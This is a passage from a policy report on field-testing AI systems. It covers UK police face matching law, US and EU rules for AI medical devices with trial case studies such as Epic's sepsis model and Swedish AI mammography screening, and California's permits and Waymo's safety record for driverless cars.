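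In the laboratory's defence, it doesn't sell or use the software, and it followed the international standards for biometric testing. Its customers can't have welcomed its conclusions about Cognitec, or about Corsight at a threshold of 50. Reviewers from the University of Kent and Ingenium Biometrics examined the NEC analysis, though Ingenium had also helped to collect the data. Only the police could have provided 178,000 custody photographs and a real deployment to film. These are good reasons to trust the measurements, but they don't address the complaint about what the laboratory didn't measure. An outside body could have decided which questions to test and still used the police's cameras.

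A more basic objection is that accuracy doesn't make police use lawful. According to the Court of Appeal's press summary, Bridges also won because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Perfectly accurate software would not have fixed that problem. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained in its *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology had spread through police forces without any specific legislation.

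The police can reply that the same judges found the force's use proportionate, since the possible benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor. Testing is relevant to proportionality because a system that often stops the wrong people affects the public more, and one that misses most wanted people has fewer benefits. But even if a system tests well, the rules about watchlists and locations are still missing.

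### Will new legislation make testing compulsory?

At the start of December 2026, Britain still had no specific law on police face matching. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. In June, digital rights groups wrote to the department with what they considered the minimum human rights protections, as Computer Weekly reported in *Civil society* (2026). The government replied on 4 November in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), saying it intended to legislate for police and other public bodies and to create an independent oversight body.

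In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published the same day, the Home Office promises to make clear that police technologies must be "rigorously and independently tested" for bias by age, gender or race. In extreme cases, the new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. Both measures would go further than Bridges, which lets a force do its own checks and ended only in a declaration that South Wales Police had broken the law.

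The promise doesn't mention operational conditions. The department describes the algorithm in its live camera vans as already independently tested, so it may well regard replayed video as sufficient. A test for bias also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a system that missed half of every group would pass. The department also said a new algorithm for retrospective searches would be available to forces from 2027. A year before this announcement, it had planned to begin operational tests of the replacement for Cognitec's software in early 2026, but the announcement includes no results from them.

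William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, advises the government on police use of these technologies. He responded on 17 November, before Parliament had received the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain these measures. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but asked who would judge whether a technology works and how national standards would emerge. A week later, the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, citing concerns about bias in face matching (*New inquiry*, 2026).

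Webster also asked which safeguards would go into the Act and which into a code of practice that the government plans to write with the new watchdog. The details that decide whether a test is any good, such as the threshold, the watchlist and the number of volunteers, seem more likely to end up in the code, which ministers could probably revise more easily than the Act.

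## Testing medical devices and health software in clinical use

Medical regulators have long had manufacturers design and pay for the tests of their own products, while others check the evidence. This arrangement has produced some excellent field tests, but the law seldom requires them. In the United States, a company that sells software for reading scans can usually satisfy regulators by running it on stored scans, without using it in anyone's treatment. The same is often true in the European Union.

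### When US law requires a test on patients

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) describes three main routes to the US market for medical devices. High-risk devices need premarket approval from the FDA, which requires the manufacturer to provide evidence of safety and effectiveness. A new kind of device with low to moderate risk can go through De Novo classification. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale.

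A new device is equivalent only if it has the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must also supply data showing that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no new kind of safety question. The FDA can ask for clinical data if it can't decide without them. Whether a device must be tested on patients therefore depends mainly on how much it differs from an older one, and much less on differences among the hospitals that buy it.

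Suppose a company makes software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans, and a similar product is already on sale. The company can usually run a benchmark test, which compares the software's results on a few hundred stored scans with radiologists' diagnoses. If doctors will read scans with the software's help, the FDA may expect a reader study, in which doctors read the same stored scans with and without it. This is closer to a scenario test, because the doctors know that nobody's treatment depends on their answers.

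The FDA can demand more when it accepts a new kind of device through the De Novo route, because it then writes "special controls" that apply to later devices of the same kind. Its controls for software that diagnoses eye disease from photographs of the retina require clinical data on performance under "anticipated conditions of use". The manufacturer must also show how much the results vary with the operator and the camera, which is a more specific requirement than any in Washington's face matching law.

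Few AI devices take the stricter routes. Alshahrani counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list by June 2026: 1,553 through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that the 510(k) route passes gaps in the evidence from one device to the next, because many predicates (the earlier devices that new ones are compared with) were never rigorously tested. Some predicates contain no AI.

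There is still a reasonable case for the route. About a quarter of the entries on the list are scanners and other imaging machines that contain some AI, and running a trial to measure how each improved ultrasound machine affects patients' health would cost a lot and reveal little. The case is much weaker for software that decides which patients a doctor looks at first.

When a study takes place, the manufacturer writes the plan, pays the clinics and has the results analysed, often by a contract research company. It can ask the FDA to comment on the plan beforehand. An ethics committee, which US law calls an institutional review board, checks the risks to participants and the consent form. The FDA must also approve the study if it poses a significant risk, but many studies of diagnostic software don't need this approval because doctors confirm each diagnosis by another method. The ethics committee's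 job is to protect participants, so it may not check whether the clinics resemble those that will buy the product. The FDA doesn't run the study, but it can ask about this when it reviews the results.

### How many authorised devices have had clinical testing

Researchers studying how manufacturers tested their devices have to rely on the public summaries of the FDA's decisions. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 1,227 of these summaries, covering nearly all AI devices authorised up to July 2025. About 10% described a prospective test, which collects new data from patients as they arrive. That share has barely changed, while the share that described testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%.

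Other counts give lower figures.

| Count | Devices | Prospective testing | Person and software tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1,227, to July 2025 | About 10% | 27% |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, to December 2025 | 30 registered trials, or 2% | Not counted |
| Review of radiology devices | 717, to June 2024 | 5% | 8% |

The radiology figures come from *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*. Abulibdeh and colleagues have the most recent count, but they included only trials in the US government's public register that they could link to a device through the FDA's summaries. They found 34 trials, four of which were retrospective, meaning they used existing data. Their table lists no trial held only in one country outside the United States, so it seems to omit the large Swedish mammography trial, although the FDA has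 cleared versions of the software used there. One in ten is probably the better estimate of prospective testing. Even that is too high an estimate of operational testing, because a company can collect new scans from patients and run its software on them months later.

Manufacturers sponsored 32 of the 34 registered trials. Most measured accuracy, and only three measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Some devices have had no clinical testing. Among those for orthopaedic surgery, 22.8% relied on their similarity to an earlier device, according to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*.

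Li and colleagues also found that, at any given time after authorisation, devices with clinical testing were 57% less likely to have a first report of a malfunction or injury. This suggests that testing may help prevent problems, but careful companies may both test more and build better products. The reports of malfunctions and injuries are also incomplete, and the language model used to identify summaries that mentioned clinical testing agreed with human readers only about 80% of the time.

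### Clinical evaluation under the EU Medical Device Regulation

The EU's 2017 medical device regulation requires a clinical evaluation of every device, which means collecting and assessing clinical data on its safety, performance and benefits. The evaluation doesn't have to include a new study on patients, which the regulation calls a clinical investigation.

The manufacturer's freedom to choose its clinical evidence depends on the device's risk class. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Class III devices need a clinical investigation, with some exceptions. In the lower classes, the manufacturer decides how much clinical evidence is enough and must justify its decision. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports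 that a large language model product first got a European approval mark as a class IIb device in 2025. The product answers doctors' questions by searching a database of clinical guidelines.

In Europe, as in the US, manufacturers can also rely on clinical data about an equivalent device, but the European test is stricter. The two products must match in technical, biological and clinical characteristics, and for software this includes the algorithm. The manufacturer also needs enough access to the other device's data to prove the match. A competitor is unlikely to provide that access, so equivalence works best for a company updating its own product. Under official guidance, software makers can use stored patient data to show clinical performance, so a benchmark test can be enough in Europe too.

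If the manufacturer runs a clinical investigation, it designs the study, pays for it and recruits hospital doctors to carry it out. An ethics committee reviews the plan, and the national authority must authorise studies of riskier devices. The notified body, which the manufacturer pays, later checks whether the clinical evaluation supports the manufacturer's claims. It can refuse a certificate or ask for more evidence.

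The public sees less of the evidence in Europe than in the US. The regulation requires a published summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so nobody can repeat Li's count in Europe for most diagnostic software.

### An early model: the eye test in primary care

The best-known early field test of medical AI took place in ten American primary care practices. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but many people with diabetes skip their yearly visit to an eye specialist. The trial tested a system from the company IDx that photographs the retina and reports whether the patient needs a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the pictures. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues described the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018).

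The company froze the software before the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease. Practice staff who had never photographed eyes operated the system after four hours' training. Specialist photographers then took a fuller set of images of each patient, and an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded those images to establish who had the disease.

Of the 819 people with usable results from both, 198 had disease serious enough to refer, and the system found 173 of them, or 87%. It correctly cleared about 90% of the others. The researchers recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases, and correcting for this barely changed the figures. The sensitivity of 87% exceeded the trial's target of 85%, but the 95% confidence interval was 82% to 91%, so the true figure could be below the target.

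An earlier version of the system had found 97% of cases in a public set of retinal photographs. The trial probably applied a stricter standard as well as harder conditions, because the Wisconsin centre had better images than the doctors who graded the public set. As with the two tests of Corsight's software, nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the setting.

IDx, which Abràmoff had founded, paid for the trial. The fixed software, outside graders and preset targets left the company fairly little room to influence the result. The FDA authorised the system in April 2018 by the De Novo route and set special controls for later products of this kind. Accuracy measured at a single visit was a sensible basis for that decision, but the trial could not show whether patients later saw a specialist or kept their sight.

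### A full field test: breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Researchers there studied whether software could safely replace one of them in most cases. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading of mammograms or to reading with AI. They later excluded 19, which left 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the other, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The software was Transpara 1.7.0 from ScreenPoint Medical, according to Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. It gave each examination a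 risk score and marked suspicious areas. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the examinations, and two read those with the highest scores.

This was an operational test in nearly every respect. The women had come for their ordinary screening, the programme's own radiologists read the images, and their decisions determined who was called back. Women could opt out but did not have to sign up, which avoided much of the bias that comes from testing only volunteers. Gommers and colleagues state that the Swedish Cancer Society, the regional cancer centres and the government paid for the research. No regulator had ordered the test, and the product was already on sale.

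The main measure was interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are a good measure because they include the cancers that screening missed, but researchers have to wait two years to count them.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
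| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports the two interval cancer rates, and epocrates reports the specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the counts are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rise of up to 20%, so they could conclude, narrowly, that screening with AI was no worse.

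Some reports claimed more than the trial established. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, for example, says that the software "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. To have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% fall, a trial would need nearly 1.2 million women, about eleven times as many as this one had.

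Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is less impressive than it looks because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 or so may be cancers that the next screening would have caught, and finding them earlier could help. Some may be slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone, and finding those raises the sensitivity while exposing women to needless treatment. Only longer follow-up can show how many are of each kind.

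The clearest benefit was the labour saved. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) repeats the interim finding that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. For a country short of radiologists, saving that much work with no loss of safety is a strong reason to adopt the system, even if the number of interval cancers hasn't changed.

The result applies to one product, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists in one country. It also came more than three years after the last woman joined the trial, by which time ScreenPoint had released newer versions. A hospital buying the current version has to assume it is at least as good as 1.7.0.

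### The Cures Act's real-world testing duty

Much of the software in hospitals doesn't go through device approval. Electronic health record systems instead get a certificate under a programme run by ONC, the US government's health technology office. Hospitals need certified systems to take full part in some Medicare programmes. As a condition of that certificate, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires the vendor to have tested its product in use, "in the type of setting in which such technology would be marketed".

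The 21st Century Cures Act requires "real world testing" of interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange and use each other's data. This testing has a narrower purpose than the testing in "operational conditions" that Washington State requires. Under ONC's rules, the vendor writes a plan each year, chooses the measures and participating customers, runs the test and publishes the results. A private certification body checks that the plan and report are complete. A typical measure is the share of patient records that arrived successfully at another hospital. The rules set no pass mark, but a vendor that discovers a fault in a certified function must report it.

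The testing duty applied to AI decision support only in part. A new certification requirement for "decision support interventions" replaced an older one on 1 January 2025, according to ONC (2023). It covered predictive tools, such as those that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. ONC placed the new requirement among its care coordination requirements, which were subject to the testing duty. Vendors therefore had to show that the decision support functions worked in real clinics, for example that staff could open the information about a tool, but not that the tool's warnings were correct.

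A separate duty dealt more directly with accuracy. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from the same date vendors had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, including how they had validated it and how well it performed. They also had to manage the tool's risks. A hospital could use these facts to ask better questions, but they described tests the vendor had chosen to run, and disclosing them did not require anyone to test the tool in the hospital.

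In 2025, ONC announced that it would not enforce some of the rules, including parts of the testing duty. In December it proposed a rule, HTI-5, to make such changes permanent, according to Mondaq's *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability*. Under the proposal, vendors would no longer submit test plans, and fewer would have to report full results, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

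ONC's HTI-5 final rule came out on 26 October 2026. It removes 14 certification requirements and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It also ends the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools and the duty to disclose 31 facts about them, which Pennic (2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule*) calls "model cards". Landi (2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*) reported that ONC had scaled back its proposal considerably, and it is unconfirmed whether the cuts to real-world testing survived in full. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

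ONC can cut back the testing rules but can't abolish the condition, because Congress wrote it into the Act. Removing the disclosures may matter more for AI. A large hospital can demand the same information in its contract, but a small one has less bargaining power and probably fewer people who could interpret it.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model shows why a hospital needs more than the vendor's figures. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, built the model to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although it had no FDA authorisation. Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems, and told customers that it scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a standard measure of the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a random patient without it.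 Random guessing would score 0.5.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), by Wong, Otles and colleagues, compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The researchers worked at the hospital and had no part in building or selling the model. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and gave alerts for 18% of all patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite these two figures as an example of failure in real-world use. About 6,970 stays triggered an alert and some 840 of them involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

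Much of the gap comes from how each side defined and timed sepsis. Epic's definition relied partly on hospital billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The model also used treatments doctors had already ordered, so it could "predict" sepsis in a patient whose doctor already suspected it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, also at Michigan, examined this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). When they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. When they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have been most useful, the figure was 53%, little better than chance.

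Epic objected that the study had not allowed for the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before they use the model. The objection is fair for the alert threshold, but tuning the threshold could not have raised the score of 0.63, which doesn't depend on it. Lyons and colleagues also found in 2023 that the model's accuracy differed widely among nine hospitals in the same network.

STAT News reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and it now advises hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training should help, but it gives each hospital a slightly different model, so other hospitals can't use Epic's figures or Michigan's to judge how well their own versions work.

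A hospital can measure the model's detection rate fairly cheaply by running it silently, with scores calculated but no alerts sent, and comparing the scores with later diagnoses. If the true rate is about 33%, the hospital needs about 340 patients with sepsis to estimate it to within five percentage points. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, that means about 5,100 hospital stays, or roughly six weeks of data. The silent run tests only the software. To find out whether alerts help patients, the hospital has to switch them on, ideally in some wards before others, and see whether treatment comes sooner.

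### Monitoring and updates after sale

The FDA accepts that testing AI devices before sale isn't enough. In a request for comments, it acknowledged that current methods "do not effectively predict" how devices will behave in real-world environments, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. It asked which performance measures hospitals and companies use and what should trigger a response when performance falls. It also asked how they use human experts to check results, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

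The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, like a request for comments, doesn't oblige anyone to measure anything. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft's advice that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, who runs the FDA's device centre, has said the agency plans to issue a final version. The FDA's agenda puts that version on its B-list, for documents the agency will finish if it has the resources.

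The EU's device regulation is firmer, requiring manufacturers to keep updating the clinical evaluation after sale with new data from patients, or to justify not collecting any. The manufacturer still chooses the method, and surveying doctors about their satisfaction is much easier than studying missed diagnoses.

Missed diagnoses are hard to monitor anywhere. Doctors find false alarms when they check them, but a missed cancer may not appear for two years, and by then the patient may have moved to another hospital. A hospital can estimate the miss rate sooner by having a doctor re-read a random sample of the scans that the software cleared. If one in 200 of those scans contains something the software missed, the sample needs thousands of scans to measure the rate with any precision.

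Like face matching software, medical software changes after it is tested. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes each intended change, the test it must pass and what could go wrong. If a new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025, according to Alshahrani.

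The plans let a company correct a fault in weeks instead of waiting for a new clearance, and they require it to choose the test before seeing the results. But the test is often a benchmark run on stored data. Small losses can also accumulate unnoticed if the plan compares each version only with the previous one. Five updates that each lose one percentage point of sensitivity would lower it from 87% to 82%. The plan should therefore compare every version with the one that went through the clinical trial.

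South Korea's Digital Medical Products Act, which took effect on 24 January 2025, permits but doesn't require the evaluation of devices in use. The provision is Article 15, whose title the country's drug and device ministry gives in English as "Real-world assessment" (MFDS, 2024). According to the paraphrase in *About Digital Medical Products Act* (MDREX, 2024), a consultancy's guide for manufacturers, a device's safety and effectiveness "can be evaluated" from data on its use.

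Under the draft rules that MDREX describes, a manufacturer that wants an evaluation reports its plan to the ministry, including its data sources and who will do the work. It may supply the device to doctors in return for records of its use. MDREX notes that the manufacturer can offer the device free or at a discount. This makes it easier to include small clinics, which formal trials usually leave out, but doctors who get a free product may be reluctant to report that it works badly.

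The ministry may take the results into account when it approves a device or a change to one. The old rules accepted only clinical trials on patients, according to *Regulatory Update on Medical Devices in the Republic of Korea* (Kwon, 2025), a presentation for the ministry. The new law also requires prior approval only for major updates. Chung, Shin and Shin (2026) welcomed the flexibility but found that Korea still lacked detailed guidelines on how to collect and analyse the data. One expert they interviewed said the law was hard to apply without procedural standards.

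Germany requires evidence from use as a condition of payment. Chung and colleagues explain that a health app can get a provisional place on the list that public insurers pay for, and the manufacturer then has a one-year trial period to show that it works. If it can't, the app loses its coverage. The scheme applies to apps with fairly low risks, and the manufacturer still runs the study. But the threat of losing coverage gives a company a strong reason to finish the study, even if it would have put off an optional one.

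## Testing automated vehicles on public roads

A company developing a driverless car eventually has to test it on public roads, among people who never agreed to take part and can't all be asked. Lawmakers have taken three approaches to this problem. Under US federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no official tests them before sale. California issues permits in stages, first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and finally for carrying the public. In Europe, an authority approves each type of vehicle after an audit, track tests and road tests.

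### Self-certification in the United States

NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, sets standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet these standards and can then sell them. NHTSA buys some cars to check, and it can order a recall if it finds a defect. None of its standards covers how well an automated system drives, so a car with ordinary controls needs no federal permission to drive itself. The manufacturer runs and monitors its own road tests and judges the results. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes involving automated systems to NHTSA.

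The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require a little more. Before selling a vehicle, the manufacturer would have to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. The manufacturer would still run and monitor its own tests and decide whether the vehicle was ready, although NHTSA could ask to see the safety case. The bill would also limit states' power to regulate how automated systems perform, which could threaten California's permits. A House subcommittee advanced the bill in February 2026, but it doesn't appear to have become law by the start of December.

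Without a federal test, requirements depend largely on the state. Arizona required no special permit for testing in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. Uber's software also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

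### California's permits, step by step

California adopted its current rules in April 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to test first off public roads, in controlled conditions that imitate each operational design domain "as closely as practicable". The manufacturer itself decides whether the car has done well enough in this scenario test to go out in traffic.

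The manufacturer then applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to test with a safety driver. It must show that it could pay $5 million in damages and must describe its safety case. The department may consult outside experts about the safety case but doesn't have to. The manufacturer doesn't have to hand over all its evidence, which may be "highly technical and voluminous", according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The safety driver works for the manufacturer, which also trains them. Drivers need a fairly clean record, with no drink-driving conviction in the previous ten years.

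After 50,000 miles with a driver, the company can apply to test without one. It must have a communication link to the car and staff who can answer a call from the emergency services within 30 seconds. It has to tell local authorities where and when it will test, but they have no veto. After another 50,000 miles, it can apply for deployment, which means operating outside a test programme.

| Stage | Miles needed first | Who is in the driver's seat | Passengers |
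|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled conditions | None | Company decides | Company decides |
| Testing with a driver | None | Company's safety driver | Public may ride free |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 with a driver | Nobody | Public may ride free |
| Driverless deployment | 50,000 more, driverless | Nobody | Public may pay, with a separate state permit |

Heavy trucks need ten times as many miles as cars at each stage, though they can drive up to 80% of them in other states. Trucks must cover their miles throughout the operational design domain and "in all conditions" in which they will drive themselves. The rule for cars omits the phrase about conditions, so a car company could apparently drive most of its 50,000 miles in good weather.

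To get a deployment permit in California, a manufacturer must certify that it has tested the vehicles and "is satisfied" that they are safe. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the testing to satisfy the department that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The department can ask for more information, but it judges the car mainly from documents. The rules don't require a driverless car to pass a road test with a state examiner, as a teenager in California must.

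According to Inside Global Tech, a company needs new approval for any of seven changes, including a new type of road, a new area or a top speed more than 15 mph higher. For cars, approval normally requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. The list includes adding an hour of service each evening but not updating the software, though an update can change how a car drives far more.

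Few companies advance from testing to deploying driverless cars. A California State Assembly paper listed 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver, down from a high of 58, and six that had received a permit to test without one. According to the paper, only Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a permit to deploy driverless cars.

In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked down, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, alleging among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, a false report that left out the dragging. Regulators who rely on a company's documents can easily miss what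 the company leaves out.

### What mileage and disengagement reports measure

For years, the best-known evidence from California's tests was the annual disengagement report, in which each company gave its test miles and its number of disengagements. A disengagement happens when a test car leaves automated mode, either because the system has failed or because the safety driver has taken over. Journalists often ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

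The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (February 2026) covers the year to November 2025. Nearly half of the more than nine million miles were driverless, according to the Assembly's paper. The total includes only driving under test permits, so it leaves out Waymo's commercial service, which is much larger and more relevant to the public.

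Neither mileage nor a ranking by disengagements accounts for how hard the driving was. Suppose one company drives 100,000 miles in central San Francisco and its drivers take over 20 times, or once every 5,000 miles. Another drives 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and its drivers take over four times, or once every 25,000 miles. The second company looks five times better, though its drivers might have to take over within an hour downtown.

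The company also influences how many disengagements it has, because it trains the safety drivers and can tell them to take over at the first doubt or to wait and see what the car does. Waiting reduces the number of disengagements but makes the test more dangerous. Waymo and Cruise reasonably criticized the measure in 2020, although companies with good numbers had welcomed press coverage of their results. Disengagements are still useful inside a company that keeps its roads and instructions the same, because a falling rate then probably means that the software is improving.

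The DMV abolished the reports in its 2026 rules, saying they gave no "meaningful safety insights". Companies now report their test miles and three kinds of event every month. The first is a safety driver taking over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably. The second is a driverless car getting stuck in a traffic lane and needing a person to move it. The third is hard braking, which the rules define as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

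The braking measure is the best of the three because a computer can apply it without human judgment. The measure of system failures is weaker because the company has to decide which takeovers were routine. Commenters on the draft rules had asked for this measure to replace disengagements so that companies wouldn't have to report routine takeovers. All three measures can miss a serious mistake, such as a car driving smoothly past a row of cones into a closed lane. The car hasn't braked hard or got stuck, and its software hasn't detected a failure.

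### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Crashes are better evidence of safety than disengagements, and Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles to compare their crash rate with human drivers'. In November, Fortune reported that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

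Waymo described the method in earlier papers, including one in 2025 covering 56.7 million miles. The company counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. It calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. Both counts include crashes regardless of fault. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more likely downtown than in the suburbs.

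To account for crashes missing from police records, Waymo's researchers used a NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. They divided the police figure for human drivers by 0.68, which raised it by about 47%. The correction is reasonable, but the national estimate may not fit San Francisco or Phoenix. If the 2026 analysis used the same correction, Waymo's reduction would still be about 74% without it, compared with 82% with it.

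A more serious difficulty is the choice of human drivers for the benchmark, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars with poor brakes. Waymo's cars are fairly new and professionally maintained. The benchmark therefore compares them with existing traffic, which is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis. It is weaker evidence of whether the software drives better than a sober adult in a new car.

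The insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Claims are useful evidence because an insurer has its own reasons to count them accurately. The study is the closest thing to an outside check, but only a partial one, because Waymo employees co-wrote it. Waymo also publishes data that let outsiders redo the crash comparison, though they have to rely on the company's own mileage figures.

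The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries on city streets is strong. The evidence on deaths is much thinner, since even 270 million miles is less than a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show that it matches the human rate. It is also hard to decide which deaths to count. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and killed a man in one of the others. Evidence is also lacking for freeways, because Waymo's 2025 paper covered only surface streets and the company first took paying passengers onto freeways that November (James 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*).

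### The freeway ban and the recalls

A year later, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. Three of its cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The department restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and "recurring incursions" into work zones despite earlier corrective action, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covered both driverless testing and the commercial service.

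Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt in the construction closure and that its cars had hit nothing. It then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too. It had offered freeway trips in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The halt was the second of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

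The ban and the 82% figure are compatible. California's rules define an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before the department can finish investigating. A car driving among road workers at freeway speed could fit that definition even if its fleet has an excellent crash record elsewhere. Human drivers also enter work zones by mistake, and Waymo could argue that its passengers now ride with people who crash more often. But when three cars running the same software enter the same closure, the fault is probably in every car that runs it, whereas a human driver's mistake is limited to that driver.

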